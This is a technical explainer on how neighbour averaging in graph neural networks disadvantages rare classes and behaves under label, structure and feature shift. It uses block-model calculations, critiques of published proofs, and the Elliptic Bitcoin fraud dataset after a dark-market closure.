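Averaging moves the minority centroid a fraction $1-h_{\min}$ of the way to the majority centroid, and the majority centroid a fraction $1-h_{\text{maj}}$ of the way to the minority centroid. This leaves a fraction $h_{\min} + h_{\text{maj}} - 1$ of the original gap between them.

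Suppose nodes connect with probability $p = 0.5$ within a class and $q = 0.1$ between classes, and there are ten majority nodes for each minority node. A minority node then has 10 × 0.1 = 1 majority neighbour for every 0.5 minority neighbours, so its same-label share is 0.333. For a majority node, the share is 5/5.1 = 0.980. Averaging moves the minority centroid 67 per cent of the way to the majority centroid and the majority centroid 2 per cent of the way to the minority centroid, leaving 31.4 per cent of the original gap. With equal classes and the same $p$ and $q$, 66.7 per cent would remain.

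| Majority nodes per minority node | Minority same-label share | Majority same-label share | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.938 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.314 |
| 30 | 0.143 | 0.993 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.998 | 0.046 |

In every row, two nodes of the same class are five times as likely to be linked as two nodes of different classes ($p = 5q$), and only the class sizes differ. A minority node has mostly minority neighbours only if $p/q$ is larger than the number of majority nodes per minority node.

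If the minority's feature has mean +1 and the majority's −1, the averages in the ten-to-one case are −0.33 and −0.96. Averaging has moved the typical minority node to the majority's side of zero. A network trained on the averages can learn a lower cut-off to account for this, but the two centroids are now only 0.63 apart, down from 2.

Strong heterophily seldom helps a rare class, although it is as useful as strong homophily when the classes are equal in size. Suppose minority nodes link only to majority nodes, and both classes have the same average number of neighbours. If majority nodes outnumber minority nodes ten to one, only a tenth of a majority node's neighbours are minority nodes on average. With features of +1 for the minority and −1 for the majority, the neighbourhood averages are −1 for the minority and −0.8 for the majority, so a tenth of the original gap remains. More of the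 gap would remain only if minority nodes had many more links than majority nodes.

### Repeated averaging, and an error in print

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*GraphSB*, 2026) call this effect minority-class assimilation. They prove an upper bound on the centroid gap that shrinks by a constant factor with each layer. This factor is the most that the layer's learned weights can stretch a vector, multiplied by the second eigenvalue of a two-by-two matrix that describes how the classes mix. The eigenvalue is the fraction of the gap that remains after one round of averaging. For the ten-to-one example they obtain 0.313, which agrees with the 0.314 above. About 10 per cent of the gap remains after two layers and about 3 per cent after three, compared with 44 and 30 per cent for classes of equal size.

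The eigenvalue is right, but the printed matrix is wrong. Its minority row is (0.333, 0.196) and its majority row is (0.067, 0.980). The weights in an average must add up to one, but these rows add up to 0.529 and 1.047 because the two off-diagonal entries are divided by the number of neighbours of the sending class instead of the receiving class. The correct rows are (0.333, 0.667) and (0.020, 0.980). Both matrices have the same eigenvalues because these depend only on the diagonal entries and the product of the other two, which are the same in both.

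The difference still matters for the argument because repeatedly applying the printed matrix would make the minority centroid settle at 29 per cent of the majority's value, and the gap would never close. With the correct rows, both centroids converge on a single point 97 per cent of the way from the original minority centroid to the original majority one.

The paper's formulas for the expected number of neighbours also have the class sizes swapped. The paper defines $n_1$ as the size of the majority and $n_2$ as that of the minority, but gives a minority node $n_1p + n_2q$ neighbours instead of $n_2p + n_1q$. An earlier version of *GraphSB* (Zhu, Rui and Wang, 2025) numbers the minority first, which makes the same formulas correct. Both versions have the right ratio, with a majority node having 3.4 times as many neighbours as a minority node in the example.

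The bound concerns only the gap and leaves out the noise, so the theorem does not establish that classification gets worse.

### Ambivalent and distant message passing

*Class-Imbalanced Graph Learning without Class Rebalancing* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a graph's links can put a rare class at a disadvantage. One is ambivalent message passing, in which a node receives many messages from other classes. The paper measures this by dividing the number of other-class nodes in the neighbourhood by the number of same-class nodes. In the ten-to-one example, this ratio is 2 for a minority node and 0.02 for a majority node.

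Distant message passing occurs when all the labelled nodes near a node belong to other classes. An unlabelled minority node in this position shares many neighbours with labelled majority nodes, so its averaged features resemble theirs, and the network has been trained to predict the majority class for such features. Training corrects predictions only on labelled nodes, and there are no labelled minority nodes nearby to correct this error.

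For the first mechanism, they prove that among direct neighbours, the minority's ratio is larger than the majority's by a factor equal to the square of the imbalance. In the example, the imbalance is ten and the factor is 2/0.02, or 100. The factor grows quickly with distance. If a minority node has one same-class neighbour on average, the theorem gives a factor of about 3,000 for two-step neighbourhoods. The proof assumes a very large block model in which each node has a limited number of neighbours and both classes have the same $p$ and $q$.

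Neither $p$ nor $q$ appears in the result, so the theorem establishes which class is more exposed but not how large the exposure is, and it may be slight. If $p$ were 100 times $q$, the ratios would be 0.1 and 0.001. These still differ by a factor of 100, but ten in eleven of a minority node's neighbours would have its label.

The theorem on distant message passing is less secure. It compares how often nodes in each class lack a nearby label of their own class, and gives a disparity of roughly $e^{(\rho-1)\beta}$, where $\rho$ is the imbalance and $\beta$ is the average number of same-class neighbours of a minority node. For $\rho = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, this is about 8,100. Liu, Qiu and colleagues conclude that labelling more minority nodes can hardly solve the problem, and that on Cora nearly all of them would need labels.

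The proof relies on an approximation that fails when few nodes have labels, as is usual. If a fraction $r$ of the minority has labels, the probability that a minority node has no labelled neighbour of its own class is $e^{-r\beta}$. The proof replaces this with $e^{-\beta}$, as if nearly every node had a label. With 1 per cent of each class labelled and $p = 5q$, the formula before the approximation gives a disparity of about 11 for direct neighbours. Labelling 10 per cent of the minority, so that both classes had the same number of labels, would reduce the disparity to 0.9 and remove this particular disadvantage in the block model.

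Liu, Qiu and colleagues also measured both mechanisms on the citation network Pubmed. The average ratio of other-class to same-class neighbours was 1.357 for the minority class and 0.179 for the majority, and 4 per cent of minority nodes lacked a nearby label of their own class, against 0.4 per cent of majority nodes. These differences match the theorems in direction, but the neighbour ratios do not test how the effect depends on imbalance. The team created the imbalance by removing minority nodes from the training set, which changes neither the edges nor the true classes, so the difference in ratios must already have been in the graph.

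Both conditions lowered accuracy, especially for the minority class. The loss was concentrated in a small group of minority nodes that had at least as many neighbours from other classes as from their own, or had no labelled node of their own class nearby.

### Wiring bias and loss bias

Models that use no graph also do badly on a rare class. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error, or loss, and if ten in eleven training examples belong to the majority class, most of that total comes from them. One can call this loss bias, to distinguish it from the wiring bias caused by averaging over majority neighbours.

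Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) study loss bias on its own, without a graph, in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They prove that when the minority contributes little to the loss, each solution for the full data lies close to a solution for the majority alone. In one experiment, they started with an image classifier fitted only to the majority, then trained it on the full data, in which about 3 per cent of the images were in the minority. The weights had to change by only 0.6 per cent, but this took 469 passes through the data because the remaining corrections were tiny. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) describes a related effect at the start of training, when performance on the minority initially gets worse because the early updates mostly fit the majority.

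Wang and colleagues present a similar result as a consequence of imbalanced graph structure. They prove that the minority class influences the weight updates less than the majority class does, by the ratio of the class sizes. However, every quantity that depends on the graph cancels in the proof, so a model without a graph would have the same ratio, which makes this a result about loss bias.

The block model can separate the two effects. Suppose there are 100 minority and 1,000 majority nodes, with the same $p$ and $q$ as before, feature means of +1 and −1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. A majority node has about 34 neighbours when a minority node has 10, and about 7 when a minority node has 2. A cut-off midway between the centroids treats the classes alike, whereas ordinary training tries to minimise the total number of errors.

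| Input | Midway cut-off | Cut-off with fewest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Own feature | 84 caught, 159 false alarms | 44 caught, 16 false alarms |
| Mean of 10 or 34 neighbours | 76 caught, 40 false alarms | 65 caught, 6 false alarms |
| Mean of 2 or 7 neighbours | 61 caught, 210 false alarms | 34 caught, 6 false alarms |

The change from the middle column to the right-hand one shows loss bias. Loss bias nearly halves the number of minority nodes that the graph-free classifier catches, even though that classifier uses no edges. The middle column shows wiring bias. If the classes were the same size and each node had ten neighbours, averaging would catch about 95 of every 100 nodes in either class. When the majority class is ten times as large, averaging catches 76 of every 100 minority nodes.

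Averaging still helps in the second row. At the cut-off with the fewest errors, it catches more minority nodes than the feature alone and raises fewer false alarms, because it reduces the noise more than it reduces the gap. In the third row, there are too few neighbours to make up for the smaller gap. Averaging catches fewer minority nodes and raises more false alarms than the feature alone at the midway cut-off, and makes about the same total number of errors at the cut-off with the fewest errors. Averaging therefore pulls minority nodes toward the majority at any density, but in a model like this the pull does net harm only when the graph is sparse or the imbalance is more extreme.

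The two biases also depend on different class proportions. Loss bias depends on the proportions among the labelled training nodes, and it stays in the weights after training. Wiring bias depends on the proportions among all the nodes in the graph, labelled or not, and it acts again each time the network makes a prediction. Giving the minority more weight in the loss moves the cut-off but does not change which neighbours the network averages. Liu, Qiu and colleagues found that adding links still helped networks whose loss they had already reweighted, which is consistent with two separate causes.

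Experiments on real graphs seldom separate the effect of averaging cleanly from that of loss bias. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Imbalance in Semi-Supervised Node Classification*, trained a graph network and a multilayer perceptron further on imbalanced data from Cora and plotted the representations. The graph network's minority classes spread out and moved closer to the other classes, while the perceptron's hardly changed. Loss bias alone should have affected both models. However, the evidence comes from two-dimensional projections of one dataset, and such projections can distort distances.

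*Distance-wise Prototypical Graph Neural Network in Node Imbalance Classification* (2021) reports that minority classes with the same imbalance ratio in training can differ considerably in performance. It hypothesises that this happens because the classes occupy different positions in the graph, but differences in the features could have the same result. Recall alone cannot identify the cause either. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) compared twelve graph methods at an imbalance of ten to one and found that high recall on the majority class sometimes hid a collapse on the minority class, which either bias could have caused.

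### When is the pull harmless?

The pull is weak if minority nodes link to each other strongly enough to offset their small number. With ten majority nodes to every minority node and $p = 100q$, a minority node's same-label share is 0.91, and 91 per cent of the gap remains. *Mitigating Homophily Disparity in Graph Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports these shares for ten real graphs with a rare class, along with the performance of a graph convolutional network. The "gap remaining" column below is the sum of the two classes' shares minus one. The last column is the network's average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Ranking nodes at random would score about the same as the class prior.

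| Graph | Class prior (%) | Rare nodes' share | Normal nodes' share | Gap remaining | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 10.3 | 0.858 | 0.977 | 0.835 | 86.0 |
| T-Finance | 4.6 | 0.543 | 0.976 | 0.519 | 60.5 |
| Elliptic (Bitcoin) | 9.8 | 0.234 | 0.985 | 0.219 | 43.1 |
| Tolokers | 21.8 | 0.476 | 0.679 | 0.155 | 33.0 |
| T-Social | 3.0 | 0.174 | 0.900 | 0.074 | 8.4 |
| Amazon | 9.5 | 0.102 | 0.968 | 0.070 | 32.8 |
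| YelpChi | 14.5 | 0.195 | 0.867 | 0.062 | 16.4 |
| Questions | 3.0 | 0.111 | 0.922 | 0.033 | 6.1 |
| DGraph-Fin | 1.3 | 0.013 | 0.997 | 0.010 | 2.3 |
| Reddit | 3.3 | 0.000 | 0.994 | −0.006 | 4.2 |

Ranking the graphs by remaining gap gives almost the same order as ranking them by performance. The match is only suggestive, because the graphs also differ in their priors and in how informative their features are. Weibo is at one end of the table. Its links join users of the same hashtag, its rare nodes mostly have rare neighbours, and the network does very well. Reddit is at the other end. The neighbours of its rare and normal nodes are almost all normal, so the neighbours' average contains next to no information about the class.

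The pull also varies between nodes in the same graph. Liu, Zheng and colleagues divided the rare-class test nodes into quarters by the share of their neighbours with the same label. On T-Finance, BWGNN, a network designed for anomaly detection, scored 87 points lower on the quarter with the lowest share than on the quarter with the highest.

A network can also avoid the harm by keeping a node's own features separate from its neighbours'. Including the node itself in a plain average helps a little. In the ten-to-one example, this raises the minority's same-label share from 0.33 to 0.56 for a node with two neighbours, but only to 0.39 for a node with ten.

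On Amazon, the graph convolutional network had an average precision of 32.8 per cent, while H2GCN, which preserves a node's own representation and also uses more distant neighbours, had 80.9. GraphSAGE also keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours', but it scored only 42.5 on Amazon, and on T-Finance it scored 11.7 against the graph convolutional network's 60.5. A network that keeps them separate still has to learn how much weight to give the neighbours, and in these tests it had only 100 labelled nodes to learn from, 20 of them from the rare class.

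The model by Liu, Zheng and colleagues has one part that smooths a node's features with its neighbours' and another that emphasises how the node differs from them. When they tested each part alone on Amazon, the smoothing part scored 32.0 and the difference part 81.5. On T-Finance, where on average more than half of a rare-class node's neighbours are also in the rare class, the smoothing part scored 77.1 and the difference part 22.0.

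## What changes for the network when the data distribution shifts?

Averaging moves a minority node toward the majority by an amount that depends on the class sizes and on how readily nodes of each class link to one another. Both can change after training, while the network's weights stay fixed. A change in class sizes can leave every node's features unchanged, so a model that ignores the graph still receives the same kind of input from each class. A graph network's input does change, because the class sizes determine the mix of neighbours it averages over.

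### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data people later use it on. The definitions below come from two papers about moving a network from one graph to another, *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2024). Both assume that each node first gets a label, and that the features and edges are then drawn at random with probabilities set by the labels. In the table, $Y$ stands for the labels, $X$ for the features and $A$ for the edges, and $P(X \mid Y)$ is the distribution of features among nodes with a given label.

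| Shift | What differs between training and use | Example with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shift | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Launderers split large payments into small ones, so illicit payments now have low amounts |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | Illicit payments fall from one in ten to one in a hundred, but those that remain look the same and link by the same rules |
| Conditional structure shift | $P(A \mid Y)$ | Launderers stop paying one another and go through exchanges, so illicit payments now link to licit ones |

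The 2023 paper introduced the term conditional structure shift and left its combination with label shift for later work. The 2024 paper addressed that combination. Conditional structure shift and label shift together make up structure shift, a change in the joint distribution of edges and labels.

### When only the class prior falls

Maganti reports that the illicit share in a Bitcoin dataset fell from 11.6 to 0.3 per cent. If illicit payments are the +1 class in the earlier examples, the one-feature graph-free classifier with a cut-off at zero catches 84 per cent of them and wrongly flags 16 per cent of licit payments. The same fall in the illicit share leaves both rates unchanged, because the feature's distribution within each class does not change, but it reduces precision from 41 to 1.6 per cent.

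Maganti treats the Bitcoin case as a label shift with roughly stable features, and concludes that a frozen classifier's recall drops while its precision holds up. For a graph-free classifier, such a shift should instead lower precision and leave recall unchanged. When fraud becomes rarer, a flag needs stronger evidence, so the boundary with the fewest errors moves toward the fraud class, as Maganti says. A frozen boundary still catches the same share of illicit payments, but it now flags too many payments overall. If recall falls, the illicit payments must look different to the classifier, and in a graph network averaging alone can cause this.

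### How the prior gets into the representations

Liu, Zou and colleagues consider two graphs where the representations of each class have the same distribution in both graphs, and edges form independently given the labels. They prove that these distributions still match after one layer of message passing if, for each class, nodes in both graphs have the same distribution of neighbour counts and the same neighbour label distribution.

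Label shift breaks the second condition even when the linking rules are fixed. Let $\pi_j$ be the prior of class $j$ and $B_{ij}$ the probability of a link between a node of class $i$ and one of class $j$. The share of class $j$ among the neighbours of a class $i$ node is

$$\frac{\pi_j B_{ij}}{\sum_k \pi_k B_{ik}}$$

which contains the priors. (With two classes it reduces to the same-label share of the previous section.) So a change that by definition leaves $P(X \mid Y)$ and $P(A \mid Y)$ alone still changes the distribution of the averaged representations within each class.

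If two payments of the same class are ten times as likely to be linked as two of different classes ($p/q = 10$), an illicit payment has a same-label share of 0.57 when 11.6 per cent of payments are illicit, and 0.03 when 0.3 per cent are. Averaging therefore moves the illicit centroid 43 per cent of the way to the licit one before the fall in the illicit share, and 97 per cent afterwards. With feature means of +1 for illicit payments and −1 for licit ones, the illicit average falls from 0.14 to −0.94, while the licit average only moves from −0.97 to −1.00. A cut-off set midway between the two averages in training would be at −0.42, so the typical illicit payment would now be classified as licit.

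The results in the table include the noise. Every node has ten neighbours, and the cut-off is set on the training graph. The last row shows a linear classifier that takes the node's own feature and the neighbours' mean as separate inputs, each weighted by how well it separated the classes in training.

| Input | Recall at 11.6% | False alarms at 11.6% | Recall at 0.3% | False alarms at 0.3% | Recall at 0.3%, cut-off moved to give 16% false alarms |
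|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own feature | 84% | 16% | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| Neighbours' mean | 89% | 4% | 6% | 3% | 22% |
| Both, separately weighted | 94% | 3% | 28% | 2% | 67% |

False alarms are the percentage of licit payments that the classifier flags. In training, the neighbours' mean was clearly the better of the first two inputs. After the shift, the classifier using it catches 6 per cent of the illicit payments, but its overall accuracy rises from 94.8 to 96.4 per cent because almost every payment is now licit.

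The result depends on the assumed ratio of 10. The rare-class share of 0.234 in the earlier table of ten graphs implies a ratio of about 3 for illicit Bitcoin transactions. At that ratio, the same-label share would be about 28 per cent before the fall and under 1 per cent after it. The pull would already have been strong before the fall, so the network would have had less recall to lose.

The ratio $p/q$ may also change, since launderers might pay one another in chains whose length does not depend on the number of launderers. To keep the same-label share at 0.57 while the prior fell to 0.3 per cent, $p/q$ would have to rise from 10 to about 436. That would be a conditional structure shift that cancels the effect of the label shift on illicit nodes. Whether a real fall in the prior harms a graph network therefore depends on how the remaining illicit nodes are connected, not on the priors alone.

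Estimating the class proportions in an unlabelled set runs into the same difficulty, because the usual methods assume that each class looks the same in training and in use. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025) show in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* that this assumption often fails on graphs. In *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026), they add that it generally fails when the training and test nodes come from different regions of the graph. Someone adjusting a detector to a new prior may therefore have trouble estimating that prior.

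*Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on how much a trained network's total error can change between two graphs. The bound has separate terms for label shift, the change in neighbour label distributions and feature shift. In the example above, the label-shift term is 0.23 and the neighbour term is 0.98, although only the prior changed. The bound multiplies the sum of these two by the highest error rate of any class in training, about 0.11 here, so it allows the total error to change by up to 0.13. The total error actually falls by less than 0.02. The bound holds, but a class of 0.3 per cent contributes almost nothing to total error, so the bound is a poor indicator of a collapse in recall.

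### Moving the threshold or rescaling the confidence

If the new prior is known, a classifier that doesn't use the graph can be corrected exactly for label shift. Each feature value still favours one class over the other by the same amount as in training, so the same correction to the odds of fraud works for every payment. In the example, the prior odds are about 44 times lower than in training, so one divides each payment's odds by 44 and flags the payments whose odds are still above the chosen threshold.

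The same correction is wrong for the neighbours' mean, because the relationship between the mean and the class has changed. A mean of −0.9 used to be a strong sign of a licit payment, but is now about equally common in both classes. The two class averages are 0.06 apart, while the noise around each has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A cut-off halfway between them catches 53 per cent of the illicit payments and flags 46 per cent of the licit ones, which is little better than chance. Moving the cut-off trades recall against false alarms, but no setting separates the classes well. When it is set to give the same 16 per cent false-alarm rate as the node's own feature, the neighbours' mean catches 22 per cent of the illicit payments, while the feature catches 84 per cent.

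Moving the decision boundary can still recover some accuracy when the shift is milder. Hsu and colleagues trained GraphSAGE on synthetic graphs with three classes in the proportions 10, 30 and 60 per cent, and tested it on graphs with classes of equal size and different linking rules. In the milder version of this shift, accuracy was 50 per cent without correction. Readjusting the network's normalisation layers to the new graph raised it to 76 per cent, and re-weighting the neighbours as well raised it to 89 per cent.

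Rescaling a model's confidence is even more limited. Temperature scaling divides the score from which the model computes its probability by a constant $T$, and is meant to improve calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. With a threshold of 50 per cent it changes no predictions, and with any other threshold it is equivalent to moving the threshold.

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, works out what structural change does to calibration in the block model with two equal classes. Take a classifier that averages over neighbours and is calibrated on a graph with homophily $h_s$, and apply it to a graph with homophily $h_t$. The answer depends on how large the class signal is after averaging, relative to the variance of a neighbour's feature:

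$$g(h) = \frac{2h-1}{1+4\rho\,h(1-h)}$$

where $\rho$ is the squared ratio of the class mean to the noise. To restore calibration, one multiplies the score by $\kappa = g(h_t)/g(h_s)$, so the best temperature is $1/\kappa$. If homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and $\rho = 1$, then $\kappa$ is 0.28, and predictions that the model makes with 90 per cent confidence are right 65 per cent of the time. At $h_t = 0.5$ they are right half the time, whatever the stated confidence. At 0.4 they are right 35 per cent of the time, and no positive temperature can repair a score that has the wrong sign.

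Bahi's simulations matched the formula closely. On five real graphs with added feature noise, a single temperature chosen using the true labels reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 0.7 and 2.4 percentage points. The temperature changes only the model's confidence, so it doesn't correct any errors.

### What a separate own-feature channel saves

The last row of the table shows the benefit of keeping a node's own feature separate from its neighbours' mean, as GraphSAGE does. With the old cut-off, recall still falls from 94 to 28 per cent. A new cut-off brings it back up to 67 per cent, because the node's own feature separates the classes as well as it did before the shift.

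The recovery is incomplete because the network learned its weights when the neighbours were informative. In the example, the neighbours' mean has 3.7 times the weight of the node's own feature. After the shift, the mean keeps this weight but contributes mostly noise. The shift would have done less harm to a network that had gained less from averaging during training.

Including the node in a plain average with its neighbours protects much less against falling homophily. In Bahi's balanced model with ten neighbours, this average loses the class signal when homophily falls to 0.45, compared with 0.5 for a mean over the neighbours alone.

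### When the wiring or the features change

If the linking rules change while the priors and features stay the same, a graph-free model's predictions don't change, but a graph network's may. In an extreme case, the same neighbourhood can indicate opposite labels before and after the change.

Liu, Li and colleagues construct such a case with two classes of equal size, illustrated here with example numbers. In the training graph, a class 0 node has on average ten neighbours in each class, and a class 1 node has ten in class 0 and five in class 1. In the second graph, a class 0 node has on average fifteen neighbours in class 0 and ten in class 1, and a class 1 node has ten in each. A node with ten neighbours in each class is therefore more likely to be in class 0 in the training graph and class 1 in the second. Some nodes have features that reveal their class, but the test covers only nodes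 whose features are missing, so the network must classify them from their neighbours. Liu, Li and colleagues prove that if one network has to produce identically distributed representations for both graphs, it misclassifies at least a quarter of the second graph's test nodes. Without that requirement, the error can approach zero as the graph grows.

Particle physics provides a practical example. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider record particles from one main collision mixed with particles from many background collisions nearby, and physicists want to separate them. The graph links particles that are close together. When the number of background collisions rises from 10 to 30, the mix of neighbours around every particle changes, and physicists often train the network on simulations where this number differs from the real one.

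Liu, Li and colleagues also measured conditional structure shift in citation data, as the average relative difference in linking probabilities between two graphs, where zero means no change. It ranged from 0.56 between two parts of Cora to 7.4 between two citation databases. This measure overstates the problem for a mean over neighbours, because it rises even when every linking probability changes by the same factor, which does not affect the mean. Such a uniform change occurs when two graphs differ in size but not in neighbours per node.

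*Explaining and Adapting Graph Conditional Shift* (Zhu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) compares a graph convolution with a graph-free classifier in the block model, measuring how often the best prediction for a given input differs between the training and test graphs. When only the wiring changes, this is zero for the graph-free classifier, and the paper concludes that a graph convolution always makes matters worse. But with two equal classes and unshifted features, the paper's formula gives zero for the graph convolution as well. The two class averages move symmetrically toward the midpoint, so the old boundary remains the best one as long as same-class links are more common. Accuracy falls because the classes overlap more, and retraining the boundary would not help. Label shift, by contrast, moves one class average and leaves the other nearly in place, so the old boundary also ends up in the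 wrong position.

The argument of Zhu and colleagues is stronger for feature shift. If the features of all nodes rise by the same amount, averaging over neighbours preserves the shift but reduces the noise, so the shift grows relative to the noise by up to the square root of the number of neighbours. In the earlier example with equal classes, ten neighbours and homophily of 0.9, raising all features by 0.8 increases the error of the graph-free classifier from 15.9 to 22.8 per cent. The error of the classifier that uses the neighbours' mean increases from 1.5 to 25 per cent, because the average for the lower class now lies exactly on the boundary. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained both kinds of model on synthetic graphs. The graph convolutions started near zero error and the perceptron near 20 per cent, but the graph convolutions lost their advantage when the shift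 was large.

On real graphs the shifts usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting, Benchmarking and Understanding Unsupervised Graph Domain Adaptation* that leaving out the neighbours generally helped on two groups of graphs with heavy label shift and hurt on most tasks in three other groups. This fits the argument about priors, but the first two groups also differed in features and wiring.

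### Nodes that change class before their neighbours do

A single node can have the same problem even when the graph as a whole changes little. If a thief takes over an honest person's account, the account's links still lead to the honest people its owner dealt with. In *Chasing Label Shifters*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) call a node a shifter if its label has changed since the previous period. They built three datasets, each a series of snapshots of one network. They trained on the early snapshots and tested on the last three to six.

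| Dataset | Nodes and links | Label | Shifters per snapshot | Accuracy on shifters | Accuracy on other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-S | 34,717 researchers, linked by co-authorship in a year | Main research area (2) | 2.6% | 47–77% | 87–97% |
| GossipCop | 6,091 social media users, linked by reading the same article in a week | Whether most of their articles are fabricated (2) | 4.1% | 41–70% | 72–88% |
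| Music | 878 listeners, linked by playing the same track in a month | Main genre (5) | 18.8% | 37–71% | 70–94% |

Seven networks designed for changing graphs all did worse on shifters in every dataset, by 16 to 50 percentage points. On Music, where a wrong answer could be any of four genres, up to 76 per cent of the errors on shifters were predictions of the listener's previous genre, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly.

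Kim and colleagues then asked what distinguishes the shifters that the networks classify correctly. The neighbours' labels mattered, but how much the features of the shifter or its neighbours had changed made almost no difference. Misclassified shifters had fewer neighbours with their new label, and had more neighbours with their old label before the change. The team calls the result embedding inertia, meaning that averaging holds the node's representation near the centroid of its old class.

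They also grouped the shifters by whether their representations were closer to the old or the new centroid. The networks correctly classified 3 per cent of the shifters closest to the old centroid and 94 per cent of those clearly closer to the new one. This comparison is nearly circular, since a classifier will naturally predict the old class for a representation near the old centroid, but it does show that the error is already in the representation before the final classification step.

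Most of these networks carry information forward from earlier snapshots, but this memory does not seem to be the main cause of the problem. An ordinary graph convolutional network without it had the same problem, scoring 46 per cent on shifters against 74 per cent on other nodes in Music. Out-of-date weights do not seem to be the main cause either. *Detecting Change, Not Just State* (Park, 2026), a talk on the same work, reports that networks retrained before every test snapshot on all earlier data, including the true labels, still did worse on every dataset than the team's own method, which was not retrained.

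Shifters may be difficult cases for any classifier. A GossipCop user becomes a shifter when the share of fabricated articles crosses 50 per cent, so many shifters may be only just past that threshold. All the models in the main comparison use the edges, so it does not show how a graph-free model would have done on the same nodes. Averaging probably causes some of the gap, since the errors are linked to the neighbours' labels, but the study does not measure how much.

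As part of their remedy, the team gave the final classifier the node's own features, without averaging, along with the network's previous prediction. In tests with one of the seven networks, this raised accuracy on shifters by between 1.5 and 4.1 points. Adding an estimate of the probability that the node had just changed class raised it by a further 5 to 14 points. The node's own features helped little until the classifier also had a signal for when to prefer them to the neighbours' features.

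## What happened to Bitcoin fraud detectors when a dark market closed?

The best-known real case of a shift after training is in the Bitcoin transactions that Weber and colleagues released, which run from January 2016 to October 2017. A few months before the end of that period, a dark market (a hidden website where people buy illegal goods with cryptocurrency) closed. Fraud detectors that had worked reasonably well until then failed almost completely, and they had not recovered by the end of the data. Label shift, which is Maganti's explanation, can't be the whole cause, because the detectors still failed after the illicit share had returned to its old level, and models that ignore the edges failed along with the graph networks.

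### The Elliptic dataset

The dataset is named after Elliptic, the cryptocurrency payment analysis company that supplied the labels. Of the 203,769 transactions, 4,545 are labelled illicit, 42,019 are labelled licit, and the other 157,205 are unlabelled. A graph network still averages over the unlabelled transactions, but they don't count towards the training loss or the scores.

The transactions come in 49 time steps about two weeks apart. Each step is a single connected network of transactions that reached the blockchain within three hours of one another. Researchers usually train on steps 1 to 34, which contain 29,894 labelled transactions, and test on steps 35 to 49, which contain 16,670. No edges join different steps, so no training transaction has a neighbour in the test period.

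The average transaction has only 2.3 neighbours, partly because of how Elliptic took the sample. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, point out that a snapshot leaves out the earlier transactions that funded the ones in it. Some transactions therefore seem to have no source of money, and others show only some of their sources. An investigator with the full blockchain would see every source.

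Elliptic labelled transactions according to who initiated them, but it has not published the list of entities, so nobody outside the company can check the labels. It also used clues such as the number of inputs, which is one of the features that the detectors receive.

### Scores over the whole test period

Weber and colleagues tested several detectors. They gave the graph-free ones either all 166 features or only the 94 that Elliptic calls local; the other 72 summarise a transaction's neighbours. Maganti repeated the comparison in 2026, running each neural network and the forest ten times and training the graph networks only on the graph of the first 34 steps. The table gives F1 for the illicit class. Logistic regression, in the last row, scores a transaction by a weighted sum of its features.

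| Detector | Uses edges | Weber and colleagues | Maganti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all features | No | 0.788 | 0.821 |
| Random forest, local features | No | 0.694 | |
| Gradient-boosted trees | No | | 0.775 |
| Graph convolution with skip connection | Yes | 0.705 | |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | | 0.689 |
| Multilayer perceptron | No | 0.653 | 0.549 |
| Graph convolution | Yes | 0.628 | 0.503 |
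| Graph attention | Yes | | 0.610 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.481 | 0.53 |

The skip connection passes a transaction's own features directly to the network's last layer, so the averaging cannot dilute them. Adding it raised recall from 0.512 to 0.623 and left precision at 0.812. The forest gained 9 points from the 72 neighbour summaries, so information about neighbours was still useful when it came in separate columns.

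Maganti's review of earlier work gives the forest in Weber and colleagues' 2019 paper an F1 of 0.64, but they reported 0.788, and none of their versions of it scored below 0.694. The error matters because Maganti claims that the new benchmark overturns a consensus that graph networks work best on this dataset. But Weber and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, named the forest as the best method in their abstract. With the correct figure, the forest would also lead the review's list, where the four published graph networks score between 0.70 and 0.77.

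The new benchmark therefore also ranks the forest first, but the ranking below it is less certain. Maganti's perceptron scores 10 points lower than the simpler one from 2019, so that perceptron's weakness may explain part of GraphSAGE's 14-point lead over it. Maganti also stopped training each neural network when its F1 on the test period stopped improving. This let the test labels influence the result and should have raised the networks' scores, but they still lost to the forest. The forest's lead doesn't show that averaging does harm, because a forest and a neural network differ in much more than their use of edges.

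### Which market closed, and when?

Weber and colleagues place the closure at step 43 but do not name the market. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, matched the transactions to the blockchain and found that the training period ends on 18 March 2017 and the test period runs from 31 March to 2 October. If the test steps are evenly spaced, step 42 falls at the start of July and step 43 in mid-July, which narrows down which market it could be.

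AlphaBay, a market for drugs, malware and money-laundering services, went offline on 5 July 2017, according to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*. The United States announced its seizure on 20 July in a press release titled *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017). Dutch authorities took down a similar market, Hansa, in the same operation. The dates make AlphaBay the most likely candidate for the market that closed, but they are the only evidence.

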